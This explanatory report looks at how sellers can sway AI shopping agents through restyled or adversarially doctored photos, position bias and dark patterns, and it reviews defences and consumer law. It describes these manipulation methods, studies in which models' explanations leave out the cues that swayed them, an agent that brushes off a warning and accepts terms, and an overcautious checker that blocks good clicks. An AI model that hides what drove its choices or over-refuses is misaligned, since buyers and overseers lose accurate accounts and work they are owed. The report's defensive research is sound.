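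This check is better at finding false content than at finding misleading style. An orange background or a sunset doesn't contradict the product data. The seller often supplies the data as well as the photo, so both may contain the same lie. A mismatch can also be an honest mistake, such as a photo of the wrong colour.

The third option is to ask a second model. Disagreement may show that position decided the choice, because models often favour different places on a page. But models also disagree for ordinary reasons. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, GPT-4o chose a product marked "Only a few left in stock" in 95% of trials at equal prices, while Claude Sonnet chose it in 19%. Agreement is also weak evidence that an agent wasn't manipulated, since the edited photos in *Visual Persuasion* swayed all nine models in the same direction.

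Comparing two models' answers is more useful for checking facts than for checking preferences. If one model identifies the watch in a photo as a Rolex and the other as a $50 watch, at least one is wrong, and a doctored image is one possible reason. The agent can then look for the brand in the listing's text or ask the buyer.

False alarms limit all these checks when manipulation is rare. Suppose one listing in 200 is manipulated, and a check catches 90% of those listings but also flags 5% of honest ones. Only about one in twelve flagged listings would be manipulated. A flag may be enough reason to look more closely at a listing, but not to accuse the seller.

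### Can an agent explain what swayed it?

The reasons an agent gives for a choice are a poor guide to whether a picture influenced it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) added marks endorsing a wrong answer to pictures, then checked whether models followed the marks and whether they mentioned them in their explanations.

In one test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to name the colour of a shape in 50 scenes, all of which it had answered correctly when they were unmarked. When marks endorsing a wrong answer were added, it gave that answer in 44 scenes, and in 40 of those it never mentioned the marks. When the researchers also added a misleading sentence to the question, its answers were slightly worse, with 49 wrong, but its explanations mentioned the cues far more often, omitting both in only six scenes.

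Most of those explanations mentioned only the sentence, and just eight of the 49 mentioned the marks in the picture. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found the same tendency across a wider range of models, whose explanations mentioned cues in images less often than cues in text. This was also true of reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, although their explanations mentioned cues more often than those of the other models.

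An agent's explanation could therefore credit a watch's reviews when the photo made the difference. An explanation that omits the photo proves little, because a model may leave it out whether or not it influenced the choice. On questions about art style and visual similarity, GPT-6 Luna followed Rahimiakbar and colleagues' misleading cues in 19 of 22 cases. Its explanations never mentioned the cues, even in the three cases where it resisted them, so they could not be used to tell when it had followed one. On a different task with recoloured photos, it followed none of the misleading cues in 48 cases, so the rate of 19 in 22 does not apply to the model in general.

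Asking a model for more explanation does not reliably reduce its errors. In 40 of the coloured-shape scenes, researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL to cite evidence and acknowledge any cues. It then mentioned the cues every time it followed them, but still gave the wrong answer in 39 scenes, as many as before. With this request, errors rose in seven of 12 combinations of model and task, fell in three and stayed the same in two.

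An agent's explanations can still point to possible manipulation. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that some models reasoned towards the right answer and then abruptly gave the wrong one. If a shopping agent says the $55 watch is better in every respect and then buys the $75 one, the purchase is worth investigating.

An auditor can also test an agent's stated reason for a choice. If an agent says it chose a watch for its 4.8-star rating, the auditor can swap the two watches' ratings and run the comparison again. If the agent still chooses the same watch, the rating probably was not the reason.

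### What a marketplace or regulator can see

An agent sees only the page that a shop sends it. If a brand's own shop recognises agents and shows them a different photo or badge from the one people see, the agent has nothing to compare it with. An outside auditor can open the same page as an agent and as an ordinary browser at the same time. A single difference is weak evidence of manipulation, because shops also vary their pages by location and run experiments on random visitors. The auditor would need to repeat the visits and look for differences that consistently depend on whether the visitor is an agent.

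Some pages that sites show only to agents are harmless, such as those with a simpler layout that loads faster, but a false "best seller" badge shown only to agents is much harder to explain innocently.

A marketplace can investigate its sellers more thoroughly because it has their original image files, the date of every change and the sales that followed, and can identify at least some purchases by agents. Suppose a watch's share of agent purchases rises from 12% to 20% after the seller uploads a new photo, while its share of human purchases rises from 12% to 13%. The 7-point difference between the increases suggests that the photo influences agents in particular.

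A model update in the same week could produce the same pattern, so the marketplace can check whether sales of similar watches with unchanged photos also shifted. It can then look at returns and complaints to see whether the agents' users were less satisfied with the watch. An agent provider could make similar comparisons across many shops, although it may not see the purchases people make without its agent.

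Marketplaces have less reason to investigate their own pages, especially if they charge sellers for the positions that agents favour. Allouah and colleagues argue that regulators as well as platforms should monitor how AI shopping affects consumers. They also propose public dashboards for comparing agents across models and releases. The dashboards would show which agents are easy to sway, but a regulator would still need companies' records to find out who was exploiting those agents.

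### From a weakness to proof of intent

Showing that an agent has a weakness, that someone tried to exploit it and that they did so deliberately takes different evidence:

| Finding | Evidence for it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is susceptible | An edit changes its choices in a controlled audit | Whether any seller uses the edit |
| Someone attempted manipulation | A false badge in a photo, a computed pixel pattern or a misleading page shown only to agents | Who was responsible, and whether it worked |
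| The attempt was deliberate | Instructions, test results or messages showing that the aim was to mislead agents | How much buyers lost |

An attempt can fail, so the lack of any effect on sales does not clear a seller who uploaded a doctored image.

The finished photo often cannot prove intent, because an honest seller could have given an image editor the same request as a manipulative one. The history of how the photo was made and chosen may reveal more. A seller who tested 40 versions on shopping agents, then kept the one that most often got them to choose its watch over a better one, would find it hard to claim coincidence. But if the seller had told an AI agent to increase sales and left the listing to it, the same history might show only what the software did, and an investigator would still have to find out what the seller knew.

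## What can agent builders and marketplaces do?

Agent builders can remove much of the advantage a product gets from its position and keep most unwanted extras out of the basket. Restyled photos are harder to deal with, because a photo also contains information the buyer may need. Marketplaces could do more, since they control the page, but some sell the prominence that sways agents. Hardly any of the tests let sellers adapt to a defence, so the results probably overstate how well the remedies would work in practice.

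### Editing photos to a common style

Cherep and colleagues tested image normalisation by telling a model to even out task-irrelevant visual differences between two pictures, then asking other models to choose between the results. They tried both one pass and three because their optimised pictures had accumulated changes over many rounds. Three passes narrowed the gap between original and optimised pictures more than one pass did. The models still chose the optimised pictures more often, and they changed their answers more often when the pictures swapped places.

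That inconsistency is not necessarily a fault, because an agent that finds two watches equally attractive can decide on price instead.

Normalisation requires many edits, with 60 needed to compare 20 watches in three passes. The editor can also introduce errors. Khanna and colleagues found that Nano Banana garbled labels and altered product shapes. An agent should therefore check factual details such as the logo in the original photo and use the normalised one only to compare looks.

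A seller could respond by searching for edits that still make agents favour its product after normalisation. An invented feature, such as an extra dial, would probably be more likely to survive than an added sunset, because the normalisation step has to treat the product in the photo as real.

### Correcting for position and labels

Kim and colleagues estimate how much a model favours each label and each place in an image, then subtract both from its answer:

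$$\hat u_j=\log p_j-\hat\alpha_j-\hat\gamma_j.$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to product $j$, $\hat\alpha_j$ is the advantage the product gets from its letter, and $\hat\gamma_j$ is the advantage it gets from its position. The remainder, $\hat u_j$, estimates the advantage that comes from the product itself.

Suppose Qwen3.8-Flash has a 30% chance of choosing a watch labelled A and a 20% chance of choosing one labelled F. Watch A leads by $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41 units of utility. But the letter A alone adds about 0.84, so if nothing else differs, watch F would lead by 0.43 without the letter's effect, or odds of about 1.5 to 1.

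The researchers estimated these effects from photos of real shelves with the products painted grey, then applied the estimates to other photos. On grey-painted shelves, the share of Qwen's choices that went to the first letter fell from 45.3% to 13.9%, close to the 9.0% expected if it chose evenly among the letters. With the products visible, the share fell from 37.3% to 10.0%.

The method works best with a probability for every option. The researchers had these for Qwen but not for Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna, so they asked each of those two models 12 times per shelf. Compared with counting the same answers, the correction raised the correlation with the models' underlying product rankings from 0.44 to 0.54 for Claude and 0.52 for GPT-6 Luna. The gain is modest, and the repeated queries add to the cost.

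The estimates apply to one model and one type of image, so a builder would have to repeat them after a model update or a shop redesign. They can't correct for the disadvantage of a product the agent never scrolled down to. They also don't remove the effect of a sunset or a yellow frame in a product's photo, because the method treats anything that moves with the product as part of it. Sellers who can no longer gain from a better position might therefore spend more on photos.

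### Asking more than once

An agent can also compare the products several times in different orders and trust only the answers that stay the same. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) tested this with a Qwen model that picked the best image from small sets for 300 prompts. In one version of the test, the model's choice changed when the order changed on 54% of prompts. Its choices beat random ones by 0.047 on the study's quality measure across all prompts, but by 0.123 on the prompts where it picked the same image every time.

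Consistent answers were much better, but the agent would have no consistent answer for more than half of its comparisons. When its picks differ, it could take the cheapest of them or ask the buyer. Shuffling would still be necessary without the letter labels, because the model still favoured the first image when arbitrary codes replaced the letters.

Shuffling the order of products matters most when the agent has little other reason to prefer one. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, the agent chose the first product in 56.3% of nearly 15,000 trials, and in about 65% when the marketing cue had little influence. Showing the products in both orders cancelled out this preference in the combined results, but it would not reduce the effect of a photo that the agent prefers regardless of order.

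### Choosing from product data

An agent can avoid most visual tricks by comparing structured product data and opening photos only when the buyer cares how the product looks, as they might with a gift.

Leaving out photos can considerably change which product an agent chooses. Kim and colleagues found that the models' product preferences on photo shelves correlated at only 0.56 to 0.60 with their preferences from a text list. Their test did not show which version served shoppers better.

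Sellers can manipulate data too. When Jiang and colleagues rewrote a product's description without adding false information, GPT-4.1 chose the product 67% of the time instead of one time in eight. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) reviews research in which an item's source, signs of authority and claims of popularity also shifted models' choices. Some agents favoured particular providers when choosing between software tools that did the same job.

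A builder can reduce this risk by showing the agent only facts that someone can check, without badges or sales text. Price is the safest fact, because the agent sees the total again at checkout. Ratings are harder for a seller to change than descriptions, though fake reviews can still inflate them. A water-resistance figure is usually the seller's own claim, and lying about it becomes more profitable once agents use it to filter products.

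### Warnings, guard models and checks before each click

Dark patterns need different defences, because the agent may choose the right watch and still buy an unwanted warranty. Cuvin and colleagues tested two defences on four agents. One was a prompt that explained dark patterns, gave examples and told the agent to avoid them. The other was a separate AI model, called a guard model, that examined each page and pointed out anything deceptive.

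On average, the warning reduced the patterns' success by 12% and the guard model reduced it by 28.6%. The average task completion rate rose from 23.4% to 42.6% with the warning and to 58.3% with the guard model. False urgency and fake popularity became much less effective. Misleading wording and buttons were harder to counter, and the guard model did worse than the warning on these, probably because they look like an ordinary part of the page. Obstruction also remained difficult to counter because an agent that recognises it still has to take several extra steps to get around it.

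Some agents ignored the warning. One wrote about the terms and conditions that "nobody reads these, but I'll humor them", then clicked to accept.

More specific warnings work better, but builders can't write them for tricks they haven't seen. Ersoy and colleagues added general cautions, examples or exact instructions for avoiding a particular trick to agents' prompts. The exact instructions worked best and cut susceptibility by about 32%, but the agents still fell for the tricks 43% of the time. The test was small, with two tasks and three runs per prompt for each agent.

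*Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) compared these defences on a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna. The tests used Ersoy and colleagues' TrickyArena and WebDecept, a set of 45 shopping tasks with seven kinds of deception. A completion counts as safe if the agent finishes the task without falling for a trick.

| Defence | TrickyArena, one pattern: deceived | Safe completions | WebDecept: deceived | Safe completions |
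|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 60.2% | 37.5% | 28.6% |
| Warning prompt | 17.0% | 69.3% | 26.7% | 31.7% |
| Guard model | 27.3% | 62.5% | 12.4% | 29.5% |
| VIGIL, a general safety defence | 15.9% | 59.1% | 9.5% | 5.4% |
| Veer, the researchers' own | 4.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% | 41.0% |

On WebDecept, the guard model prevented two-thirds of the deceptions but barely increased safe completions, because the agent finished fewer tasks. VIGIL prevented more deceptions, but the agent completed only about one task in ten with it.

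Veer did best because it corrects the page instead of just blocking a click. Suppose a shop has added a $12 warranty to the basket. Clicking "Checkout" is still the right next step, but it would buy something the user never requested. Before the click, Veer compares the likely result with the user's original request, and the page cannot change what that request authorises. Veer then plans how to remove the warranty and checks that each step worked.

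The drawback was that the completion rate across all WebDecept tasks fell from 47.6% to 41.0%. Some tasks had no specified safe way to finish, so stopping may have been correct. Among the rest, the completion rate rose from 50.2% to 57.3%.

Veer checks whether a purchase is authorised, but not whether it is a good one. If an orange background leads an agent to pick a worse watch that still costs under $80, Veer does not correct the choice.

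A checker can also be too cautious. In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a checker called DUDE to approve or reject each click, with a much larger penalty for approving a deceptive click than for rejecting a good one. Without DUDE, the small open agent UI-TARS was deceived in 23.5% of tasks and completed 43.5%. With a 2-billion-parameter version of DUDE, the agent was never deceived but completed only 35.5%. With a larger version, it was deceived in 1.5% of tasks and completed 58%.

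DUDE also gives agents written lessons drawn from past failures. Yang and colleagues tested a version called DUDE-S2, which apparently uses only those lessons, and the agent fell for slightly more of TrickyArena's single patterns than it did with no defence.

### Clearer requests and human approval

Making the request specific is one of the easiest defences. When requests were specific, the models tested by Kim and colleagues usually chose the right product regardless of its position or label. An agent could therefore ask one or two questions before it starts, such as whether someone buying a watch will swim with it. The agent should not share the answers with a seller's agent, since Alavi and Nozari showed that conversations between the two can reveal what a buyer would pay.

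Human approval can catch some of the remaining mistakes. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 22 people completed eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator on eight others, with one dark pattern in each task. They oversaw Operator by watching recordings of it, and letting a recording continue counted as approval. The table shows how often people avoided some of the patterns.

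| Pattern | Working alone | Overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Extra item added to the basket | 70% | 100% |
| Preselected option | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Unnecessary sharing of personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Important information hidden | 20% | 33% |
| Unnecessary registration | 40% | 25% |

Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show improvement in only 10. Of the other six, four were already at 100% and two got worse. Each percentage is based on only about 11 people, so the differences on individual tasks are uncertain.

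Operator was partly responsible for these results. In a separate test without an overseer, it avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Overseers avoided those five, shown in the last five rows of the table, between 25% and 82% of the time, so asking a person does not guarantee a good decision.

Overseeing the agent also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product Operator had selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made its choices. This is a serious weakness for shopping, because people can't object that the agent passed over a cheaper watch if they never saw it.

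Tang and colleagues recommend that approval screens show which options the agent considered and what it checked. One participant asked for the top three choices. For the watch, even one line would help, such as "I chose the $75 watch over a similar one at $55 because it has better reviews." The buyer could then check the reviews or take the cheaper watch.

An agent could save its questions for close decisions, extra charges and requests for personal data, so that people don't start approving everything.

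### Defences against doctored photos

No general defence reliably stops adversarial images. Zhang and colleagues, who doctored the photo of the candy watch, report that earlier defences either were quickly broken or worked only against a narrow set of attacks. Training a model to be more honest does not help, because it is already honestly describing what it sees.

If a defence blocks 95% of doctored photos, a seller who tests 20 versions before uploading one still has a 64% chance of finding at least one that gets through, assuming the attempts are independent.

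Builders can make a shopping agent harder to fool by having it read the text first. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, doctoring an entire screenshot of a news article made models misidentify the person in it. When the question directed a model to the article's text, the model named the right person. A shopping agent could similarly take the brand and price from the listing's text and stop if the photo contradicts them.

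Zhang and colleagues also mention cryptographic checks that tie a photo to the camera that took it. These could reveal later edits, but many honest sellers edit their photos. An unedited photo can also show a better watch than the one the seller ships.

### What marketplaces can change

Retailers already decide what agents can do on their sites, and their limits differ. Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Some shops let agents fill a cart and pay, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026). A retailer that admits agents could also give them a page that is harder to exploit.

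**Photo standards.** A marketplace could require one photo of each product on a plain background, without added text or badges. It could check or normalise the photo once, when the seller uploads it. If 1,000 agents each normalised photos of the same 20 watches in three passes, they would make 60,000 edits, while the marketplace would make 60. Sellers could keep their lifestyle photos on the product page. The rule would not stop hidden pixel changes, and sellers could still photograph an unusually good sample.

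**A uniform view for agents.** Marketplaces could show agents every listing at the same size and on the same background, and shuffle the order on each visit. No seller would then profit from an agent's preference for a certain position, but the buyer could still end up with a product chosen for its position. If listings were sorted by price instead, with the lowest first, an agent that prefers the top of the page would favour cheaper products, including poor ones. Either change would reduce what sellers pay for prominent placement, so marketplaces have a financial reason to resist it.

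A marketplace could audit listings by looking for products whose sales to agents jump after a photo change, then buying a few and comparing them with their listings. Test purchases are slow and expensive, but they can reveal a false photo even when the product data contain the same false claim. Most products flagged automatically may turn out to be accurately listed, so a flag should lead to an inspection rather than immediate removal. The marketplace would also need an outside auditor for its own badges and rankings.

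### What commerce and payment protocols verify

Protocols make it easier for agents to buy and harder for someone to alter an order, but they do not check whether the agent chose well.

*Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) lets an agent find products, fill a cart, pay and track the order without custom software for each shop. UCP can give the agent product data without a web page's colours and badges. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) lists the evidence UCP provides: records of product discovery, checkout, orders and fulfilment. Those records can show what someone ordered, but they don't establish that the seller's photo was accurate.

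The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds signed permissions called mandates. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes three steps:

1. The user, or an agent acting for them, signs the goal of the purchase.
2. The shopping agent collects offers and builds a cart from those it ranks highest, and the chosen merchant signs the cart.
3. The user's wallet signs permission to pay for that cart with a particular card.

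*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) explains that the signatures make later changes detectable and that each mandate has an expiry date. But the merchant fully controls the free text that the agent reads while ranking offers. A misleading description could therefore lead the agent to choose that merchant's offer before the merchant signs anything, and every signature would still be valid.

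AP2 also lets users authorise purchases before the agent starts shopping, through "open" mandates (*Beyond the Mandate*, 2026). Software can check that a purchase is within a limit such as $80, but a signature cannot prove that a $75 watch was the best choice within that limit. A signed record of the offers the agent considered would help an auditor investigate the choice later, though it would also reveal more about the buyer.

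Builders will probably have to support several protocols, since PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single one will win. A safeguard that exists in only one protocol would not protect agents when they use another.

### Combining the remedies for one purchase

For the waterproof watch under $80, an agent could combine the cheaper remedies like this:

1. Ask what the watch is for. The buyer says swimming and has no strong views about looks.
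2. Collect data on every watch under $80, including those far down the page, and leave out badges and sales text.
3. Keep only watches that the data list as suitable for swimming.
4. Compare the remaining watches without photos in several orders. If the answer changes, choose the cheapest of the watches picked.
5. Open the original photos of the two best candidates and check them against the data.
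6. Before paying, remove anything the buyer did not request.
7. Show the buyer the chosen watch, the runner-up, the price difference and the reason for the choice.

The earlier example of two equally suitable watches, priced at $55 and $75, shows roughly how much some of these steps save. The $75 watch has a restaged photo worth 0.5 units of utility. The first three rows assume that the agent responds to price as Claude Sonnet 4 did in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, and the fourth uses the range for Kim and colleagues' budget shoppers.

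| What the agent does | Buyer's average loss |
|---|---|
| Uses the photos as supplied | $10.00 |
| Normalises them, halving the photo's effect | $8.75 |
| Ignores the photos | $7.55 |
| Ignores the photos and shops on a tight budget | $2.60 to $6.30 |
| Takes the cheaper watch when both are equally suitable | $0 |

Ignoring the photos prevents only about a quarter of the loss, because the agent sometimes overpays even without them. The price rule saves more, but it relies on accurate data. If the $55 watch is only splash-proof and its seller lists it as suitable for swimming, the rule picks the wrong watch every time. Unless the photo or the reviews show that the listing is false, the buyer may not find out until they swim with the watch.

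## Does existing consumer law protect people who shop through agents?

Existing consumer law only partly protects people who shop through agents. In the EU, the US and the UK, it generally prohibits false photos and hidden charges, whether a person or an agent reads the page. It offers much less protection when a seller says nothing false but tailors a listing to what agents favour, because the main legal tests concern what a human consumer would believe or decide. No court in these places appears to have ruled on such a case.

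The earlier example of two $75 watches illustrates the difficulties. A buyer who wants to swim loses $30 by getting the splash-proof one. The seller of that watch tests its photo on several agents, finds that an orange background wins more sales, and adds one. The listing states the water resistance correctly. An agent picks the watch, and its user approves the payment without opening either listing.

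### The EU's average consumer

The main EU law here is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It covers the orange photo because a commercial practice includes any conduct directly connected with selling a product to consumers. The definition doesn't require a person to look at the page.

The directive's main rules apply only if a practice is likely to make the average consumer take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. A transactional decision is a consumer's decision about whether, how or on what terms to buy, pay for or keep a product. The EU's Court of Justice reads the term broadly, and held in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) that it includes a decision to enter a shop. Users of Muse and ChatGPT Wallet still approve each payment, so a regulator could argue that the orange background distorted that approval. If agents start paying without asking, the user's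 only decision will be to delegate the purchase, which happens before the agent sees any photo.

EU consumer law uses the average consumer as a standard, meaning a person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and careful. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even this person's decisions, but the standard still described a human. In *Consumer Law for AI Agents*, Busch (2025) argues that AI agents challenge the law's premise that humans make consumption decisions.

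A court could judge the page as if a person had seen it. The seller would then almost certainly win, because an orange background deceives hardly anyone. The court could instead judge the page by the standard of an average consumer who shops through an ordinary agent. That test fits modern shopping better, but the court would have to decide which agent is ordinary, and different agents favour different colours.

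A third possibility is to treat agent users as a group that the seller has targeted. The directive already requires a practice aimed at a particular group to be judged by its effect on that group's average member, and it gives extra protection to people who are vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity. But people who use agents are not especially credulous, although their software may be easy to mislead.

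Even if a court took the agent into account, it would still need to find that the seller broke one of the directive's rules:

- **Misleading practices** include a presentation that is likely to deceive, even if each fact in it is correct. The orange background gives no false impression of the watch, so this rule probably does not help the buyer. It would help if the photo showed the splash-proof watch under water.
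- **Aggressive practices** involve harassment, coercion or undue influence, which means using a position of power to put pressure on the consumer. A bright colour does none of these things.
- **The general rule** covers practices that fall short of professional diligence and materially distort consumers' behaviour. It is the best route against the orange photo, because the seller's own tests could show that it meant to draw agents away from a better watch. The seller would reply that shops have always used bright packaging.

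The directive also lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator does not have to show how they affect an average consumer. The list includes false claims that an offer is about to end and search results that hide paid placement. Many of the deceptive designs tested on agents are therefore easier to challenge than a colourful photo.

### Why newer EU laws add little

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It could apply to a marketplace that turned the listing orange, but it would not apply to a seller who uploads a photo or to a brand's website that sells only its own goods.

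Article 25 also has a large exemption for practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law already covers. If "covers" means everything within the directive's scope, nearly all selling to consumers falls outside Article 25, including an orange listing that the directive allows. If it means only what the directive prohibits, Article 25 could still apply to that listing. The proposed Digital Fairness Act may settle some of these questions.

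The AI Act's ban on manipulative AI is a poor fit for sellers who manipulate shopping agents. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Its drafters had in mind AI that manipulates people, but here the AI is the target, and an ordinary photo may be enough to sway it. A seller who made the photo with an AI image editor would have used an AI system, but a regulator would still have to show that the system distorted a person's behaviour and that a loss of, for example, $30 on a watch counts as significant harm.

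### Deception and unfairness in the United States

*Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (Dickinson, 2026) describes the basic concern of consumer protection law as "the usurpation of the consumer's autonomy by deception or coercion". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive and unfair practices, with a separate test for each.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to show that the practice misled anyone. An underwater photo of the splash-proof watch could therefore be deceptive even if only agents opened the page, because it would probably mislead a person who saw it. The orange background makes no claim about the watch, so a deception case against it would be weak.

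Unfairness does not depend on a false belief, so it fits agents better. To be unfair, a practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Small losses can be substantial if enough people suffer them. The earlier estimate was that a better photo costs buyers an average of $2.45 per purchase, which would add up to about $2.5 million over a million purchases.

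The dispute would probably centre on whether buyers could have avoided the loss. The seller would argue that buyers could have opened both listings before approving the payment. The FTC could answer that this defeats the purpose of using an agent, and that users had no reason to suspect that a background colour had influenced its choice. The FTC won a roughly similar argument in 2016, when a federal court held that Amazon had unfairly billed parents for in-app purchases their children made without the parents' informed consent, although those parents, unlike people who use shopping agents, had not delegated their shopping.

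The FTC's largest dark-pattern case also involved Amazon. The agency sued in 2023, accusing the company of signing people up for its Prime subscription without proper consent and making it hard to cancel. Amazon settled during the trial in September 2025, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and to give customers a clear button for declining Prime.

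The seller of an orange watch faces much less legal risk. The Prime penalty was based on a separate law about online subscriptions, which does not apply to a single purchase. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling also ended the FTC's usual shortcut for getting court-ordered refunds under its general powers. Many state laws let consumers sue, but few people would go to court over $30.

Experts disagree about how agents will change the US standard. In Watwe's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard*, Canal Aruoba suggests agents could change the standard because they "blur the chain of persuasion". Willis doubts consumers should need technology to defend themselves against businesses' technology, and expects businesses to win any such contest. Willis would prefer something like a building code for websites, with standard features such as recognisable cancellation buttons.

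### The UK: similar tests, stronger enforcement

In April 2025 the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the UK regulations that had implemented the EU directive. The Act keeps the concepts of the average consumer and the transactional decision, so the orange photo would probably raise the same problems as in the EU.

Enforcement has changed more. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now decide that a business has broken consumer law without first going to court. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

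The CMA tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) that they are responsible for an agent's actions as they would be for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. In one example, a deal-comparison service that uses an agent to find customers the cheapest offers should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. OpenAI or Meta would presumably have similar duties when their agents compare products for UK users.

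The companion research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and could steer people towards more profitable but less suitable products. It considers that an agent which misleads consumers or steers them against their economic interests is likely to break the law. Neither document deals with a seller who steers someone else's honest agent. The general rules still apply to that seller, but the CMA has not explained how it would judge the average consumer in such a case.

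### Does misleading a machine mislead its user?

The best argument that existing consumer law protects people who shop through AI agents is based on how the law treats human assistants. If a seller lies to an assistant who then buys the product, the person the assistant was shopping for can usually take action against the seller. Likewise, a seller who wants an AI agent's order to bind its user should not be able to say that the agent's mistakes have nothing to do with the user.

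This works well for false statements. If a photo of the watch under water falsely suggests that it is suitable for swimming, the agent passes that falsehood on by buying the watch for that use. It works less well for the orange background, because the agent passes on no false claim. The user may wrongly believe that the agent chose on merit, but the seller never said so.

Courts could also consider the people on each side instead of the software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which involved a program that traded at roughly 250 times the market rate, the majority of Singapore's highest court looked at what the program's programmer knew and intended. By that reasoning, the seller's tests on agents would matter more than anything inside the model. But the program in that case followed fixed rules, and nobody can predict every choice an AI model will make.

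In UK criminal law, the Fraud Act 2006 explicitly covers false representations made to a machine, with or without human involvement. Parliament added this because many lawyers thought only a human mind could be deceived. A seller who dishonestly doctored a photo so that agents would mistake a candy watch for an Apple Watch could therefore commit fraud even if no person ever saw the photo. Consumer law in the UK and EU has no equally explicit provision.

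The table gives the likely position for different kinds of presentation. Courts have not tested the less certain answers.

| What the seller does | EU and UK | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an orange background after testing it on agents | Probably lawful, with professional diligence the best argument against it | Not deceptive, and unfairness would be hard to prove |
| Shows the watch accurately at sunset | Lawful | Lawful |
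| Shows a splash-proof watch under water | Misleading | Deceptive |
| Alters pixels so that agents see another brand | Unclear under consumer law, probably fraud in the UK | Unfairness fits better than deception |
| Shows a false "best seller" badge only to agents | Probably unlawful, but the seller could argue that no consumer saw it | Strong unfairness case if buyers lose money |

A true photo can be unlawful, but usually because of what it implies or leaves out. Making a photo attractive to agents is probably not unlawful in itself, even if the seller ran hundreds of tests to do it. A rule against this would also be hard to write, since the same tests could lead an honest seller to a clearer photo.

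### Who pays for a mistaken purchase?

A sale made through an agent usually binds the user. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* cites the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 52 US states and territories have adopted. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can act without a person reviewing each step, and it allows such programs to form a contract even if nobody knew about the individual deal.

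The act also lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's automated system, if that system gave them no chance to correct the error. The rule covers errors by an individual, so it probably does not apply if the buyer's own agent orders ten watches instead of one.

European law reaches a similar result through mandates, the authority a user gives an agent. According to Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, an agent is not a legal person but a technical means of expressing the user's will. The agent's click binds the user only if the agent acts under an enforceable mandate and the shop follows the rules for online contracts, which include a chance to review and correct the order.

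What the buyer can recover depends on the mistake:

| What went wrong | Likely remedy |
|---|---|
| The agent chose a worse watch from an accurate listing | In the EU and UK, a return within 14 days of delivery; in the US, whatever the shop's policy allows |
| The agent left a preselected $12 warranty in the basket | In the EU and UK, a refund of the warranty; in the US, possibly a claim for an unfair or deceptive practice |
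| The listing was false | A refund or damages from the seller, or a card dispute |
| The agent ignored the $80 limit | Often a claim against the agent provider, because the shop may be able to enforce the sale |

For many purchases in the EU and UK, the 14-day right to withdraw does more for the buyer than any rule on manipulation. The buyer does not have to give a reason or prove that a visual feature, such as an orange background, influenced an AI model. A $30 loss could shrink to the cost of return postage. However, the buyer has to notice the mistake in time, and the right has exceptions, including hotel bookings for fixed dates.

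Card protection helps with some of the other mistakes. US law requires card issuers to let customers dispute charges, for instance when goods are defective. But an accurately described watch that merely suits the buyer less well is not defective, and the payment is not unauthorised in the usual sense, since the user gave the agent permission to buy. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that card-network rules now address purchases by agents. The records that payment protocols keep should help most when an agent exceeded a clear limit.

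Agent providers could also be liable for poor service. In the UK, for example, a business that charges for a service must perform it with reasonable care and skill. A provider that knew its agent favoured the first product on the page and did nothing about it might not meet that standard. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) notes that human agents also make mistakes with routine purchases, but AI agents may make them faster and at greater cost. A court could therefore excuse an isolated bad choice more readily than a known bias repeated across millions of orders.

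In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied responsibility for wrong information its chatbot gave a passenger about discounted fares, but a Canadian tribunal ordered it to compensate the passenger. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the reverse situation, in which a customer denies responsibility for what their agent agreed to. It proposes that organisations refuse unregistered agents, which would make it clearer whose agent placed an order.

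### Does the buyer need better rules or a better agent?

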